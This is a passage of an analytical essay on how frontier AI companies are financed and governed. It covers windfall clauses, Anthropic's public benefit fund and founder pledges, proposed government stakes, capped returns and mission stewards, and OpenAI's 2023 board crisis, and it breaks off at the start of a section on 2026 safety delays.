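A company earning more than 1% of world output would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend the distributor in court or put pressure on judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and share any AI that would give it an advantage in the lawsuit, but they concede that this can't guarantee the rule of law.

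A tax would be easier to enforce than a commitment and would have more democratic legitimacy. The report supports taxes in principle, but argues that governments spend most of their revenue on their own citizens, whereas a distributor could send money anywhere. A company can also sign a commitment without waiting for a legislature to act.

### Ownership before the profits arrive

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that the clause pays out too late. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, they argue that the company's owners would by then have enough political power to overturn or ignore the commitment, and less reason to compromise with workers if AI had replaced most of them. They prefer "predistribution", which means spreading ownership, skills and access to the technology before the wealth becomes concentrated.

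Their essay understates how much the clause would collect from a company with profits equal to 10% of world output. It gives the donation as about 1.81% of the profits, but the brackets produce 1.81% of world output, or about 18% of the profits. This correction does not affect the timing objection. Huang and Manning also doubt that a company could grow so large, because governments would probably break it up or nationalise it first. The United States broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at about 0.4% of world output. Their doubt fits poorly with their worry about unchecked power, since a government strong enough to break up a company could probably also make it keep its contracts.

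Only one of the essay's six suggested policies concerns ownership of AI companies. It would reward the people whose labour goes into AI and encourage companies to list their shares. The others include sharing computing power internationally, building internet infrastructure and developing tools that help workers instead of replacing them. Investors can't bring about most of these policies through a term sheet. A stock-market listing mainly helps people who have savings to invest, so somebody would have to hold shares for everyone else to give them a stake.

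### A promise, shares or a warrant

A startup could put any of these ideas into its financing documents, and each would affect the other owners differently. In the example company, the investor holds 2 million of the 10 million shares, and the founders and employees hold the other 8 million.

The company would make its promise to donate in a contract with a named charity and disclose the contract to investors in the stock purchase agreement. It owes nothing until its profits or sale price pass a set threshold. After that, the charity is a creditor and is paid before shareholders. Anyone who buys the whole company takes on the obligation and will pay less for the company as a result.

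Giving shares to a public fund takes effect at once. About 526,000 new non-voting shares would give the fund 5% and reduce the investor's stake from 20% to 19%. Creating the new class requires a charter amendment, which existing investors may be able to block. The lawyers should also exempt the gift from the anti-dilution clause. Otherwise the standard formula would treat the free shares as a sale at a price of zero and raise the investor's stake back to 19.8%, leaving the founders and employees to absorb nearly all the dilution.

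A warrant gives the fund the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose the fund may buy 1 million shares at $300 each, 30 times what the investor paid. The warrant is worth exercising only if the company's value passes $3bn, and it would earn the fund about $182m in a $5bn sale. Investors would probably accept a warrant most readily, because the public gets nothing in most outcomes.

O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a similar instrument, a bond that converts into shares only when the company earns windfall profits. They worry that investors would favour competitors that had not signed the clause. If the charity holds its claim as shares, the company can still offer new investors preferred stock that ranks ahead of it. This makes fundraising easier, but every later round could push the public further down the payout order.

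### What Anthropic and its founders have promised

In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its stock to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, or help workers displaced by AI. It cannot use the shares for lobbying or political giving.

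The initial stake is about 847 million non-voting Class N shares, according to *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026). It was worth about $70bn at the $83 offering price. If each step requires the company's value to rise 50% from the previous step, and the board approves both additions, a company that grows to 2.25 times its baseline value would have put 9% of its shares in the fund, which would then be worth about four times its initial value.

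The first 5% becomes a firm commitment only if the stockholders approve it, and the later additions are optional. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity to allow different kinds of giving, but a charity would have answered to state attorneys general, as OpenAI's nonprofit did. A company can normally rewrite the rules of a subsidiary it wholly owns, so unless Anthropic gives an outsider the right to enforce the fund's purpose, the public will have to rely on Anthropic's board to uphold it. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that, as of October, Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline or how it would govern the fund.

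The seven founders have also made a personal pledge. Fortune (2026) described it as a promise to donate 80% of their wealth, while Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, described it as 80% of their equity, worth $112bn at the offering price. The difference is small as long as nearly all their wealth is Anthropic stock. Each founder would keep about $4bn. A public pledge that names no recipient or date generally gives no charity the right to sue, so this one depends on the founders' good faith and reputations.

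Employees have pledged shares too, and Anthropic has promised to match them. Faisal cites a TechCrunch estimate of $23bn in employee pledges and $53bn in matching gifts, based on a share price of about $95. Sultan and Shah put the combined total, including the new fund, at roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027, and the price may change a lot before then. On the second day of trading, the shares fell to $88.91 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), reducing the value of the fund's stake by about $7bn.

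### Proposals for government stakes

OpenAI's foundation already holds shares for a charitable purpose. In April 2026, OpenAI also called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. Thubron (2026), in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, reports that Sam Altman had raised the idea of a government stake with President Trump in 2025. By June 2026, officials had held preliminary talks with leading AI companies, though reportedly not with Anthropic, about the companies voluntarily handing over shares. Trump said that "pieces" of the companies could go to the American public. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, writes that OpenAI reportedly discussed a 5% stake.

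Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed requiring OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other leading AI companies to transfer half their stock to a national wealth fund. The government would receive voting shares and equal representation on each board (PYMNTS, *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*). The fund would pay yearly dividends to Americans and could support health care, education and housing. Sanders argues that AI grew out of publicly funded research and shared human knowledge (Business Report, *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*). He has since introduced the bill and values the fund at $7tn. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) objects that AI companies are too unlike the industries that usually finance sovereign wealth funds, such as Norway's.

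Some governments have asked for equity in return for support. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, which has received public help with computing, according to Kalash. In August 2025, the US government acquired 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9bn, without board seats. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reported that the stake had reached $61bn before falling to about $41bn. The Intel deal was one of 43 involving shares or warrants that the administration had announced by October 2026. These deals show that a government can obtain equity when it has money or permits to offer. Frontier AI companies need power, chips and government contracts, so they may find a "voluntary" request hard to refuse.

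### Whether sharing profits slows a race

If a company must give away part of a huge success, its owners have less to gain from being first. In the launch example, testing before launch slightly lowers the chance of a $5bn sale but adds a good chance of a $100m one. The example shows how much the owners would have to give away before they chose differently.

| Term | Public receives from a $5bn sale | Investor's expected gain from launching early |
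|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $12m |
| 5% of shares | $250m | $11m |
| Warrant for 1 million shares at $300 | $182m | $11.3m |
| Donation of 20% of the price above $1bn | $800m | $8.8m |
| Donation of 50% of the price above $1bn | $2bn | $4m |
| Donation of 80% of the price above $1bn | $3.2bn | −$0.8m |

The claim is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the effect is small at every donation rate AI companies have offered. The investor and the founders change their choices only when the donation exceeds 75% of the part of the price above $1bn. The threshold is the same for both because the donation reduces everyone's proceeds. This is an advantage over a cap on investors alone, which left the founders wanting to launch early.

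The Windfall Clause has much higher thresholds, and its designers ensured that a company would always keep more money by earning more, so as not to discourage innovation. They added that some discouragement might be acceptable where the public bears much of the risk, but a 20% rate on profits above 1% of world output can hardly affect a launch that might bring in $5bn.

Competition weakens the effect further. If only one company signs, its investors can move their money to a rival that hasn't signed, which may then get ahead. Even if every company signs, the winner still controls the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares profits but not control. Some founders may care more about that control than about the money.

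The effect of the Anthropic founders' pledge is uncertain for another reason, which is that it depends on how much the founders value the money they give away. A 10% rise in the share price would add $2bn to each founder's stake, of which the founder would keep about $400m and charities would receive about $1.6bn. A founder who wanted only personal wealth would have much less reason to hurry than before the pledge. But a founder who valued the charities' money as highly as their own would have as much reason to hurry as before, and might find hurrying easier to justify.

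### When the beneficiary wants growth

A charity or public fund with uncapped shares has the same financial reason to hurry as other shareholders. In the launch example, a fund with 5% of the company expects $25m if the company launches immediately and $22m if it tests first. With the warrant, the fund expects $18.2m and $14.5m, so its preference for an immediate launch is proportionally stronger. This is because the warrant pays nothing in the modest $100m sale. Anthropic's promise of extra shares as the company grows has a similar effect on its fund.

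But a public fund also has reason to count harm to the public. Managers who counted the $100m of expected damage to outsiders would choose the tests. Managers told only to maximise the fund's value would skip them unless the fund's other holdings bore enough of the damage. If all of it fell on other companies in which the fund also held 5%, the fund's expected loss would be $5m, more than the $3m it gained from an early launch. Holding diversified assets, as OpenAI suggests for a Public Wealth Fund, would therefore reduce the conflict of interest, while a fund that held only AI stocks would face it in full.

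The conflict does more damage when the beneficiary has power over the company. Anthropic's fund has no ordinary vote, so it can't press for a faster launch at a shareholder meeting. By contrast, OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company whose shares pay for its charitable work. Charities hoping for grants from either could become reluctant to criticise the donor. The nonprofit that holds a single share and the right to enforce the safety covenant described earlier would no longer be disinterested if most of its budget came from the company's stock.

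A government that owns shares in AI companies can also change the laws that apply to them. Under Sanders's plan, a safety rule that reduced the companies' value by a tenth would cost the $7tn fund $700bn, or about $2,000 for each American, and voters expecting a dividend might oppose the rule. O'Keefe and colleagues listed this kind of pressure as a benefit of signing the Windfall Clause, since people who expect to share in a company's success may discourage their government from interfering with it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want public shareholders partly as insurance against regulation.

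The same concern has come up over the government's existing holdings. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, said in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". Public directors could use their votes to make the companies more careful, as Sanders would argue, but a government that wanted faster growth or an advantage over China could use the same votes to push the companies to hurry. Non-voting shares would prevent this direct pressure, though the government would still profit from weak regulation. It could reduce that temptation by selling the shares on a fixed schedule, investing the proceeds broadly and leaving safety rules to an agency whose budget doesn't depend on the fund.

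## Why alternative terms remain rare in frontier AI funding

Windfall commitments cost investors little today because they pay out only after an enormous success. Return caps and mission stewards are very rare in startups, and they require investors to give up potential returns or some control as soon as they invest. Weiss says limits on anyone's upside were practically unheard of in startups before OpenAI adopted them. Some reasons for this rarity apply to any startup that raises venture capital, and others come from the sums that frontier AI companies need.

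### What a cap does to a fund

Suppose a $500m fund makes 25 investments of $20m. Fifteen fail completely, eight return only the money invested, for a total of $160m, and two succeed. To triple its money the fund needs $1.5bn, so the two successes must return the other $1.34bn, or $670m each, which is 33.5 times the amount invested in each.

| Cap on every investment | From the two successes | Whole fund | Multiple |
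|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.34bn | $1.5bn | 3x |
| 20x | $800m | $960m | 1.92x |
| 10x | $400m | $560m | 1.12x |
| 3x | $120m | $280m | 0.56x |

With a 10x cap, the fund barely gets its money back after ten years. If its backers also paid a 2% yearly fee, another $100m over the decade, they would have put in $600m and received $560m.

A lower share price would give the fund a bigger stake for its $20m, but the most it could receive from each company would still be $200m, because the cap is a multiple of the sum invested. The fund would instead need about seven of its 25 companies to reach the cap. Power-law returns affect even loans to startups. Weiss notes that lenders often ask for a warrant, so that a share in the few big successes makes up for the borrowers who default.

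The argument is strongest against capping returns on every company in an early-stage fund. If only one of the 25 companies has a 10x cap, there is an 8% chance that it is one of the two successes, and even then the fund roughly doubles its money. A 50x cap would not reduce this fund's returns.

A cap on returns is less likely to limit late investors, because they buy at higher valuations. In June 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $965bn, the data company PitchBook put the company's fair value at $1.65tn in the most optimistic estimate in *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). Even if Anthropic were worth that much and then grew in value by 12% a year, the return PitchBook assumed shareholders require, someone who bought at $965bn would wait more than nine years to reach a 5x cap. Yet OpenAI's late investors reportedly insisted on removing their caps. They may have hoped for much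 higher returns than such estimates imply, or simply wanted shares they could easily sell.

### The pull of the standard form

*Standardization and Innovation in Venture Capital Contracting* (Bartlett, 2023) attributes much of the NVCA model's dominance to a handful of law firms. Six firms advised the company raising money in nearly 60% of the roughly 7,500 US venture financings of at least $1m in 2021. By 2022 more than half of the six seem to have had a firm-wide policy of using the NVCA charter. Lawyers work faster with wording they have used before, and neither side has to spend time finding out what it means.

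Investors often reuse terms from their own earlier deals. *Different Problem, Same Solution*, a study of 4,561 venture contracts, found that 46% of the time, an investor reused the exact payout terms of one of its previous five contracts. Later rounds also tend to copy the terms of earlier ones.

Besides adding legal fees, an unusual structure can make investors lose interest in a startup. Weiss points out that venture investors meet dozens of companies for each one they back. A startup whose structure looks like trouble at first may not get a second meeting. Bartlett told Murray that a standard form can become hard to change, which would be worse if the industry had settled on the wrong model.

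However, the form is less rigid than its 85% share of 2022 charters suggests. In 2020 its drafters added a veto over cryptocurrency offerings, which startups had used to raise money and which the old vetoes didn't clearly cover. Companies can also add to the model without abandoning it. In 2004, 86% of the charters in Bartlett's sample authorised just one class of common stock and one series of preferred. By 2022 only 5% did, mainly because startups had issued other securities to their earliest investors. (The published version, Bartlett (2026), gives 83% and 4%.) Common stock with extra votes for founders never appeared in more than 5% of a year's charters. Lawyers seem to adapt the form readily for securities that investors already hold, but much less often for ones that only founders want.

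Legal fees can't explain much of why alternative terms are rare at the frontier. An extra $200,000 in fees would be 1% of a $20m round, but only 0.01% of the $2bn that Thinking Machines raised.

### Tax, pay and control

OpenAI put its capped returns in a limited liability company (LLC), a form used by only about 6% of US startups between late 2013 and 2020, according to figures Weiss cites. An LLC normally pays no income tax. Its profits and losses pass to its owners for tax purposes, which can require the pension funds and endowments that invest in a venture fund to file US tax returns. Owners also miss out on a valuable tax break for shares in small corporations, and employees' equity is more complicated to tax. An LLC would probably have to become a corporation before listing its shares.

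An LLC can choose to be taxed like a corporation, though Weiss suspects that some investors would have lost interest before learning this. More importantly, most alternative terms don't need an LLC. Anthropic's trust, for example, holds a class of stock in an ordinary Delaware corporation with a public benefit purpose. Tax helps explain why startups didn't copy OpenAI's legal form, but not why so few of them limit returns or give votes to a mission steward.

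Pay is a harder problem. Startups often offer lower salaries than large technology companies and make up the difference with shares that might become very valuable. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $1m, with a 5% chance that they rise fiftyfold and a 95% chance that they end up worthless. Their expected value is $2.5m. A 10x cap reduces that to $500,000, and replacing the difference in cash over four years would cost the company another $500,000 a year, or $50m a year for 100 such engineers. Thinking Machines could pay that, but the example company, which raised $20m, could not.

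A company can avoid making recruitment harder by capping only its investors' returns, but its employees then keep their full reward for an early launch. OpenAI capped its employees' returns as well and still recruited the people who built ChatGPT. Some may have cared about the mission, and others may have thought the cap was too high to matter.

Terms that move control also have drawbacks. Venture investors like to be able to block a sale at a low price, or to push for a sale when a company is doing badly and they could use the money elsewhere. Weiss expects them to ask for a lower share price if a mission steward takes over those decisions. Founders might also put less into a company that could replace them over a debatable judgement about safety.

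### How often public benefit corporations raise money

Nobody seems to have counted the startups with return caps or mission stewards, but there are good figures for public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are a much milder departure from the standard. *The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021) found 707 funding rounds in 295 Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, worth more than $2.5bn. Weiss compares this with about 50,000 venture investments in the same years, which would make the PBC share 1.4%. The comparison is rough because the 707 rounds include investments by accelerators and wealthy individuals.

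Newer figures are similar. Chen and Mezzanotti count more than 6,000 PBCs registered in Delaware by the end of 2024. PBCs made up about 1% of the corporations formed there since 2013, peaking at 1.3% in 2020. Their share of venture deals averaged 1.2% across states and quarters.

The deal counts are therefore low mainly because few founders choose the form. Public benefit corporations (PBCs) make up 1% of new corporations and get a little over 1% of the deals, so investors aren't shutting them out. Nine of the ten investors that took part in the most PBC rounds in Dorff and colleagues' data were ordinary profit-seeking firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Google's venture arm. Of the startups that converted to PBC status and also raised venture capital, nearly 12% converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment, which suggests that some investors made the change part of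 the deal.

There is some evidence that investors are more cautious about putting larger sums into public benefit corporations (PBCs). Dorff and colleagues found little difference in the amounts raised in the earliest rounds, but in late-stage rounds the median PBC raised $5m and the median ordinary startup raised $21m. Chen and Mezzanotti, using more recent data, found that the average deal was slightly larger for PBCs ($20.3m) than for other companies ($18.8m). Both findings can be true because a few very large rounds can raise the average without changing the median.

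These counts also give every company equal weight, whatever its value. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs, and together they were worth more than $1.8tn in June 2026. PBC status, the mildest alternative, is therefore already common at the frontier, while the stronger ones are missing. Investors who accept PBC status give up neither votes nor profit, so their acceptance is little evidence of how they would respond to a profit cap.

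### Rounds too large for venture funds

The $500m fund in the example would be a respectable size for most startups, but it is tiny compared with the rounds frontier AI companies now raise.

| Financing | Amount | $500m funds needed if each invested everything |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, July 2025 | $2bn | 4 |
| OpenAI, led by SoftBank, 2025 | $40bn | 80 |
| Anthropic, about 100 days in early 2026 | about $66bn | 132 |
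| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122bn | 244 |

The Anthropic figure is an estimate based on PitchBook's ratios of revenue to capital raised. No fund would put all its money into one company. OpenAI's March round would have taken 6,100 investments of $20m each.

This leaves few possible lead investors, with technology companies foremost among them. According to data Weiss cites, deals with at least one corporate investor accounted for 89.7% of the money that went into generative AI startups worldwide in the first nine and a half months of 2023. That figure includes money from other investors in the same deals, but few large rounds went ahead without a corporate investor. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders among outside companies and, by PitchBook's account, also its largest sources of revenue, because they resell its models to their own cloud customers. PitchBook guessed that they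 accounted for 15% to 30% of Anthropic's revenue.

Debt is the obvious capped investment because a lender receives only interest and its money back, however well the company does. Frontier companies use some debt. For example, xAI raised $5bn in debt alongside $5bn in equity in mid-2025. A lender would also have good reason to prefer the safety tests in the launch example, but interest falls due whether or not the tests are finished. PitchBook reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had generated no free cash flow over its lifetime. Anthropic would therefore have had to service a large loan with money raised from shareholders.

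Long computing contracts create a similar burden. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25bn a month until May 2029 for computing from SpaceX, which owns the competing AI developer xAI. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, but PitchBook estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3bn to $5bn.

Sovereign wealth funds can invest very large sums and don't have to wind up after ten years, so in principle they could wait for a capped return. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority in Anthropic. But a government may want data centres, access to models or diplomatic favours as well as profit. A company worried about AI in the hands of authoritarian states would ideally be able to refuse such an investor, but refusing becomes harder as computing costs grow.

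Repeated fundraising also puts existing terms at risk. Weiss observes that OpenAI's investors gained bargaining power as the company needed more money, and pushed harder against its structure.

### Investors who want technology or customers

Corporate investors don't have the venture fund's problem with caps. In an interview survey of corporate venture units, the teams that large companies set up to invest in startups, only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones. Weiss gives the sample as 79 units, but the abstract of Strebulaev and Wang's *Organizational Structure and Decision-Making in Corporate Venture Capital* gives it as 74, or 78% of the active units at S&P 500 companies.

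Some corporate venture capital units did not track their financial returns at all, according to *A Peek Inside the Hidden, Messy World of Corporate Venture Capital* (Rinker, 2022). One finance chief promised to write off every investment as a research expense on the day the deal closed. Only 15% of the people interviewed received a share of the profits, and nearly two-thirds got no bonus tied to how their investments performed, so a cap on returns would not reduce most interviewees' own pay.

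There are exceptions. Google's venture arm, GV, said in 2019 that it sought only financial returns, a mandate it shared with just 6% of corporate units, according to Global Corporate Venturing's *Profiles of two CVCs a decade after formation*. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Resolve Muddled Objectives in Corporate Venture Capital* recommends that most units put strategic gains first but also seek a return. The survey also predates the largest AI deals, many of which parent companies funded directly from their balance sheets rather than through a venture unit. A chief executive who commits $10bn of shareholders' money will presumably watch the return more closely than a unit with a small budget.

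Even so, a cap limits only part of what such an investor can earn. Suppose a cloud company invests $1bn in an AI startup with a 3x cap, so it can make at most $2bn in profit on its shares. The startup then spends $2bn a year on the cloud company's computing services for five years. If the cloud company keeps 30% of that as profit, it makes another $3bn, which isn't capped. If a delayed launch halved the startup's spending on computing for one year, the cloud company would lose $300m in profit, whether or not its shares had reached the cap.

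Early access to technology can be worth even more and is hard to value. Weiss expects a corporate investor that mainly wants this access to push for faster development even when its return is capped. A cap could also count profits from the computing contract, but the startup would then need to know its supplier's costs, which cloud companies guard closely.

So a cap on returns changes behaviour least among the investors who can most easily accept it. It could still share the gains, though it would not make those investors any more patient about safety. If the cloud company's shares would otherwise have earned $10bn, a $3bn cap would leave $7bn for whoever owns the excess, such as a charity.

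Corporate investors can easily accept non-voting shares for much the same reason, and also because a formal role can attract scrutiny from competition regulators. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board while regulators were examining its ties to the company.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic could afford

OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious counterexamples, since both raised enormous sums on unusual terms. Weiss thinks they could do so because investors were desperate to back them. Anthropic's first three rounds were far larger than was normal for their stage:

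| Round | Anthropic raised | Median startup at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First (Series A), 2021 | $124m | $11m |
| Second (Series B), 2022 | $580m | $23m |
| Third (Series C), 2023 | $450m | $25m |

Research that Weiss cites also finds that founders who have already built a successful company get better terms in general. In a shorter article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Weiss adds that two companies are too small a sample to generalise from, and that the same structures would hurt startups with less prominent founders.

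Anthropic limited investors' votes but left their returns uncapped, and there is little sign that this hurt it much. PitchBook gives governance a fifth of the weight when it rates frontier AI companies. In June, before outsiders knew how Anthropic would divide its votes, PitchBook scored its governance at 8 out of 10 and thought the prospectus might lower that to 5.5. The drop would have taken half a point off an overall score of 8.2, but PitchBook estimated that a gross margin below 35% would cut the company's value by at least 70%. Investors in a company growing this fast seem to care far more about its margins than its governance.

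A discount for unusual terms also costs existing shareholders less when a company sells only a small part of itself. Suppose investors take 10% off the valuation because of a mission steward. The example company, raising $20m at a valuation of $100m, would give up 22.2% of its shares instead of 20%. Anthropic, raising $66bn at $965bn, would give up 7.6% instead of 6.8%. The small company's founders would lose 2.8% of the stake they would otherwise have kept, while Anthropic's existing shareholders would lose less than 1% of theirs.

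OpenAI's caps on investor returns are weaker evidence, because OpenAI removed them once they were likely to cost investors significant money. The case shows that a famous company can raise billions under a cap that returns are far from reaching, but not that it can keep a cap that is likely to limit them.

Fame is not a full explanation either, because other famous founders could have asked for such terms and apparently didn't. The founder of Thinking Machines reportedly bargained for personal voting power instead. For startups without famous founders, the PBC figures suggest that a company can state a mission and still raise venture capital. There is little evidence on return caps beyond funds like Indie.vc, whose own backers withdrew.

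### Philanthropic and public money

Investors who don't need a large profit could offer different terms, and such investors were important early funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk gave OpenAI about $38m. Investors known for worrying about catastrophic risks from AI, rather than conventional venture firms, led Anthropic's first two rounds, which raised $704m in total. But that is less than 1% of what OpenAI raised in March 2026 alone.

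Impact investors have more money. Dorff and colleagues cite an estimate that over 1,300 organisations managed $502bn in impact investments in 2018. OpenAI's March funding round equals about a quarter of that total, and the average organisation managed less than $400m across all its impact investments. Governments can raise larger sums, but so far they have spent them on other things. The US government's $8.9bn investment in Intel would have covered 7% of OpenAI's round.

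The only charitable pools of a comparable size are the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's public benefit fund, and both hold their wealth in AI shares. Neither can spend that wealth on another company without first selling shares or borrowing against them.

Smaller sums could still help if they came early. One per cent of the OpenAI Foundation's original $130bn stake would pay for ten first rounds the size of Anthropic's. A donor that led such a round could ask for a mission steward before any other investor had a veto. Later investors tend to copy earlier terms, which would help preserve the steward's role, at least until the company needed billions. If the foundation were the donor, however, the startup would have to decide whether it wanted a lead investor whose wealth depended on the success of a competitor, OpenAI.

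## Whether the terms changed safety decisions

A donor that invests early may be able to install a mission steward, but this, like any other unusual term, is worthwhile only if it changes what the company does. The table compares the main unusual terms that founders and investors have used. It omits safety covenants because no startup seems to have published one that it signed.

| Term | What it altered | Whom it bound | Who could enforce it | Who could remove it | Did it last? |
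|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious Ventures' values page, 2017 | Stated expectations | Nobody, unless the charter or contracts repeated it | Nobody, with the same exception | Either side, by ignoring it | Little evidence of use |
| Indie.vc's capped repayments | Investors' return and exit | The startup and the fund | Either party to the contract | Both parties; a large later round also ended them | No: the fund closed in 2021 and returned without them |
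| Sharetribe's golden share, 2018 | Control over a sale | Later owners | The Purpose Foundation, by veto | Nobody without the foundation's consent | No reported change |
| OpenAI's return caps, 2019 | Maximum payout | Investors and employees | The nonprofit | OpenAI, with Microsoft's consent and no objection from two attorneys general | No: they ended in October 2025 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control, 2019 | Who runs the business | Managers and investors | The nonprofit's board and the attorneys general | The same parties as for the caps | Yes, in a new form |
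| xAI's benefit-corporation status, 2023 | Directors' duties | Directors | Mainly shareholders | Two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares | No: it ended by May 2024 |
| Anthropic's trust, 2023 | Who elects most directors | Anthropic and its shareholders | The trustees, through the board | A large supermajority of shareholders, under the 2023 terms | Yes, beside a newer voting share for the founders |
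| Murati's reported board vote at Thinking Machines, 2025 | Who wins a board vote | The other directors | Murati | Not public | No reported change |

Most of the terms that shifted voting power have lasted, while OpenAI and Indie.vc both gave up their limits on returns. But a term can last for years without affecting anything. Showing that one changed a safety decision would require identifying a release or a training run that went differently because of it, and no public account of these companies seems to do so. In the nearest case, from 2025, OpenAI's charitable status let two attorneys general press for continued nonprofit control, which changed the company's structure but not a product.

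### A public-spirited controller under threat

Full legal control of a company may change little if the company depends on someone else to survive. Weiss shows this with a small bargaining model. A startup's controller cares only about society's interest and knows what each product is worth to society. Releasing the product as it stands is worth V, net of any harm. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product somewhat less profitable. The company is nearly out of cash, and its investor threatens to withdraw and force it to close unless it ships the product at once, without the feature. Closing is worth 0 because a closed company produces nothing.

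| Starting value V | Controller's choice without the threat | Controller's choice under the threat | Cost of the threat to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | No release (0) | Close (0) | 0 |
| −5 | Release with the feature (5) | Close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | Release with the feature (15) | Release without it (5) | 10 |

Society gets the larger of V + 10 and 0 without the threat, and the larger of V and 0 with it. When V is −10 or lower, society loses nothing from the threat, because even the safer product would do at least as much harm as good. As V rises from −10 to 0, the loss rises from 0 to 10, and it stays at 10 when V is above 0.

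At a starting value of 5, the controller gives in, which is the right choice on these assumptions because a flawed but useful product is better than none. Weiss concludes that conceding to investors does not prove that a controller is corrupt or insincere. Only a controller who wanted to minimise risk above all else could ignore the threat completely, and such a controller would also deprive people of useful products.

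In the model, the investor always carries out its threat to close the company. A real investor might be bluffing, because it would lose its own stake. When V is 5, giving in yields a certain 5, while refusing yields 15 if the investor backs down and 0 if it doesn't. The controller should therefore refuse if it puts the chance of a bluff above one in three. This threshold rises with the usefulness of the product, because refusing puts more at risk, and it reaches five in six when V is 50.

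An investor can threaten to stop funding a startup without having a board seat or a veto. Venture funds supply money in stages, and when existing investors refuse to continue, new ones take it as a bad sign. A cloud provider can threaten to withhold computing power, and a founder whom investors regard as irreplaceable can threaten to leave. Weiss therefore asks which person or firm the startup most needs to keep. The threat from investors is much weaker when a company has several years of cash, though its staff can still quit.

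### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board came under strong pressure of that kind after it removed Sam Altman as chief executive and as a director on 17 November 2023. On paper, the board had almost complete power over the business. Bylaws from 2016 reportedly allowed only the directors to appoint and dismiss board members, though it is unclear whether those rules still applied.

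The pressure to reinstate Altman came from employees and investors OpenAI depended on. Almost all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned. Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there, and investors considered writing down their stakes to zero. The board reinstated him five days after the dismissal. The nonprofit kept its legal powers, but three of the four directors who had supported the removal lost their seats. In his first lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk alleged that Altman had hand-picked the new directors and that Microsoft had approved them.

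This outcome fits Weiss's model, since directors with legal control gave way to people who could empty the company of staff. But it is an imperfect test because the dispute was about who should run OpenAI rather than whether to drop a safety feature. Employees might have been less united behind a chief executive who wanted to release something they thought dangerous.

The crisis also suggests that a company's closure can be worse for society than Weiss's model assumes. If OpenAI had collapsed, many of its staff would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. With V at −5, a public-spirited board that valued this outcome at −8 to society, instead of 0, would release a harmful product without the safety feature, because −5 is better than −8. The threat would leave society worse off by 10 instead of 5.

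OpenAI's return caps were in force throughout the crisis and didn't help the board. Employees' stakes were capped too, but a cap far above what a stake is worth barely reduces what its owner would lose if the company collapsed.

### What an outside steward can judge

A steward with no financial stake, whom nobody can pressure, avoids a conflict of interest but may still decide badly by failing to recognise a danger.

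Recognising a danger takes technical skill, which means knowing how a system works and might fail. It also takes what Weiss calls policy skill, an understanding of what a failure would do to society. The balance depends on the product. Anyone can see what it would mean to lose control of an AI system that selects targets for nuclear missiles, but estimating how likely that is takes technical knowledge. Software that builds personal music playlists is easy to understand, but it is harder to tell whether it narrows people's tastes or reinforces cultural prejudice. A thoughtful outsider could judge the playlist software as well as its engineers could, but not the missile system.

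Founders' technical advantage over outside directors is greatest before a product exists. Appointing experts to the board reduces that advantage but doesn't eliminate it, because directors don't work on the product every day. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, has described that job as governance rather than day-to-day operations.

A steward can ask the founders whether their product is dangerous. If they say it is, the steward can believe them, since the warning costs them money. If they say it is safe, the steward can't easily tell whether the advice is honest or self-interested, and may block a harmless product.

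A rough calculation suggests how much a steward needs to know. Suppose a company develops ten products. Eight would each bring society a net gain of 10, and two would each do net harm of 30. A founder who releases everything produces a total of 80 − 60 = 20. A steward who misjudges a fraction *e* of the good products and the same fraction of the bad ones produces, on average:

80 × (1 − e) − 60 × e = 80 − 140e

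The steward does better than this founder if the steward's error rate is below 43%. A more careful founder, who releases all the good products and stops one of the two harmful ones, produces 50, and the steward needs an error rate below 21% to do better than that. An outsider can therefore improve on a reckless founder's decisions while knowing much less than the founder, but needs expertise to improve on a careful founder's.

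Weiss suggests that professional stewards might one day serve several startups at once and spread their costs. A firm of such stewards could afford engineers to run its own tests, but it would depend on fees from the companies it supervised unless somebody else paid.

### Costly decisions in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays for the sake of safety, and each company's own managers announced the decision.

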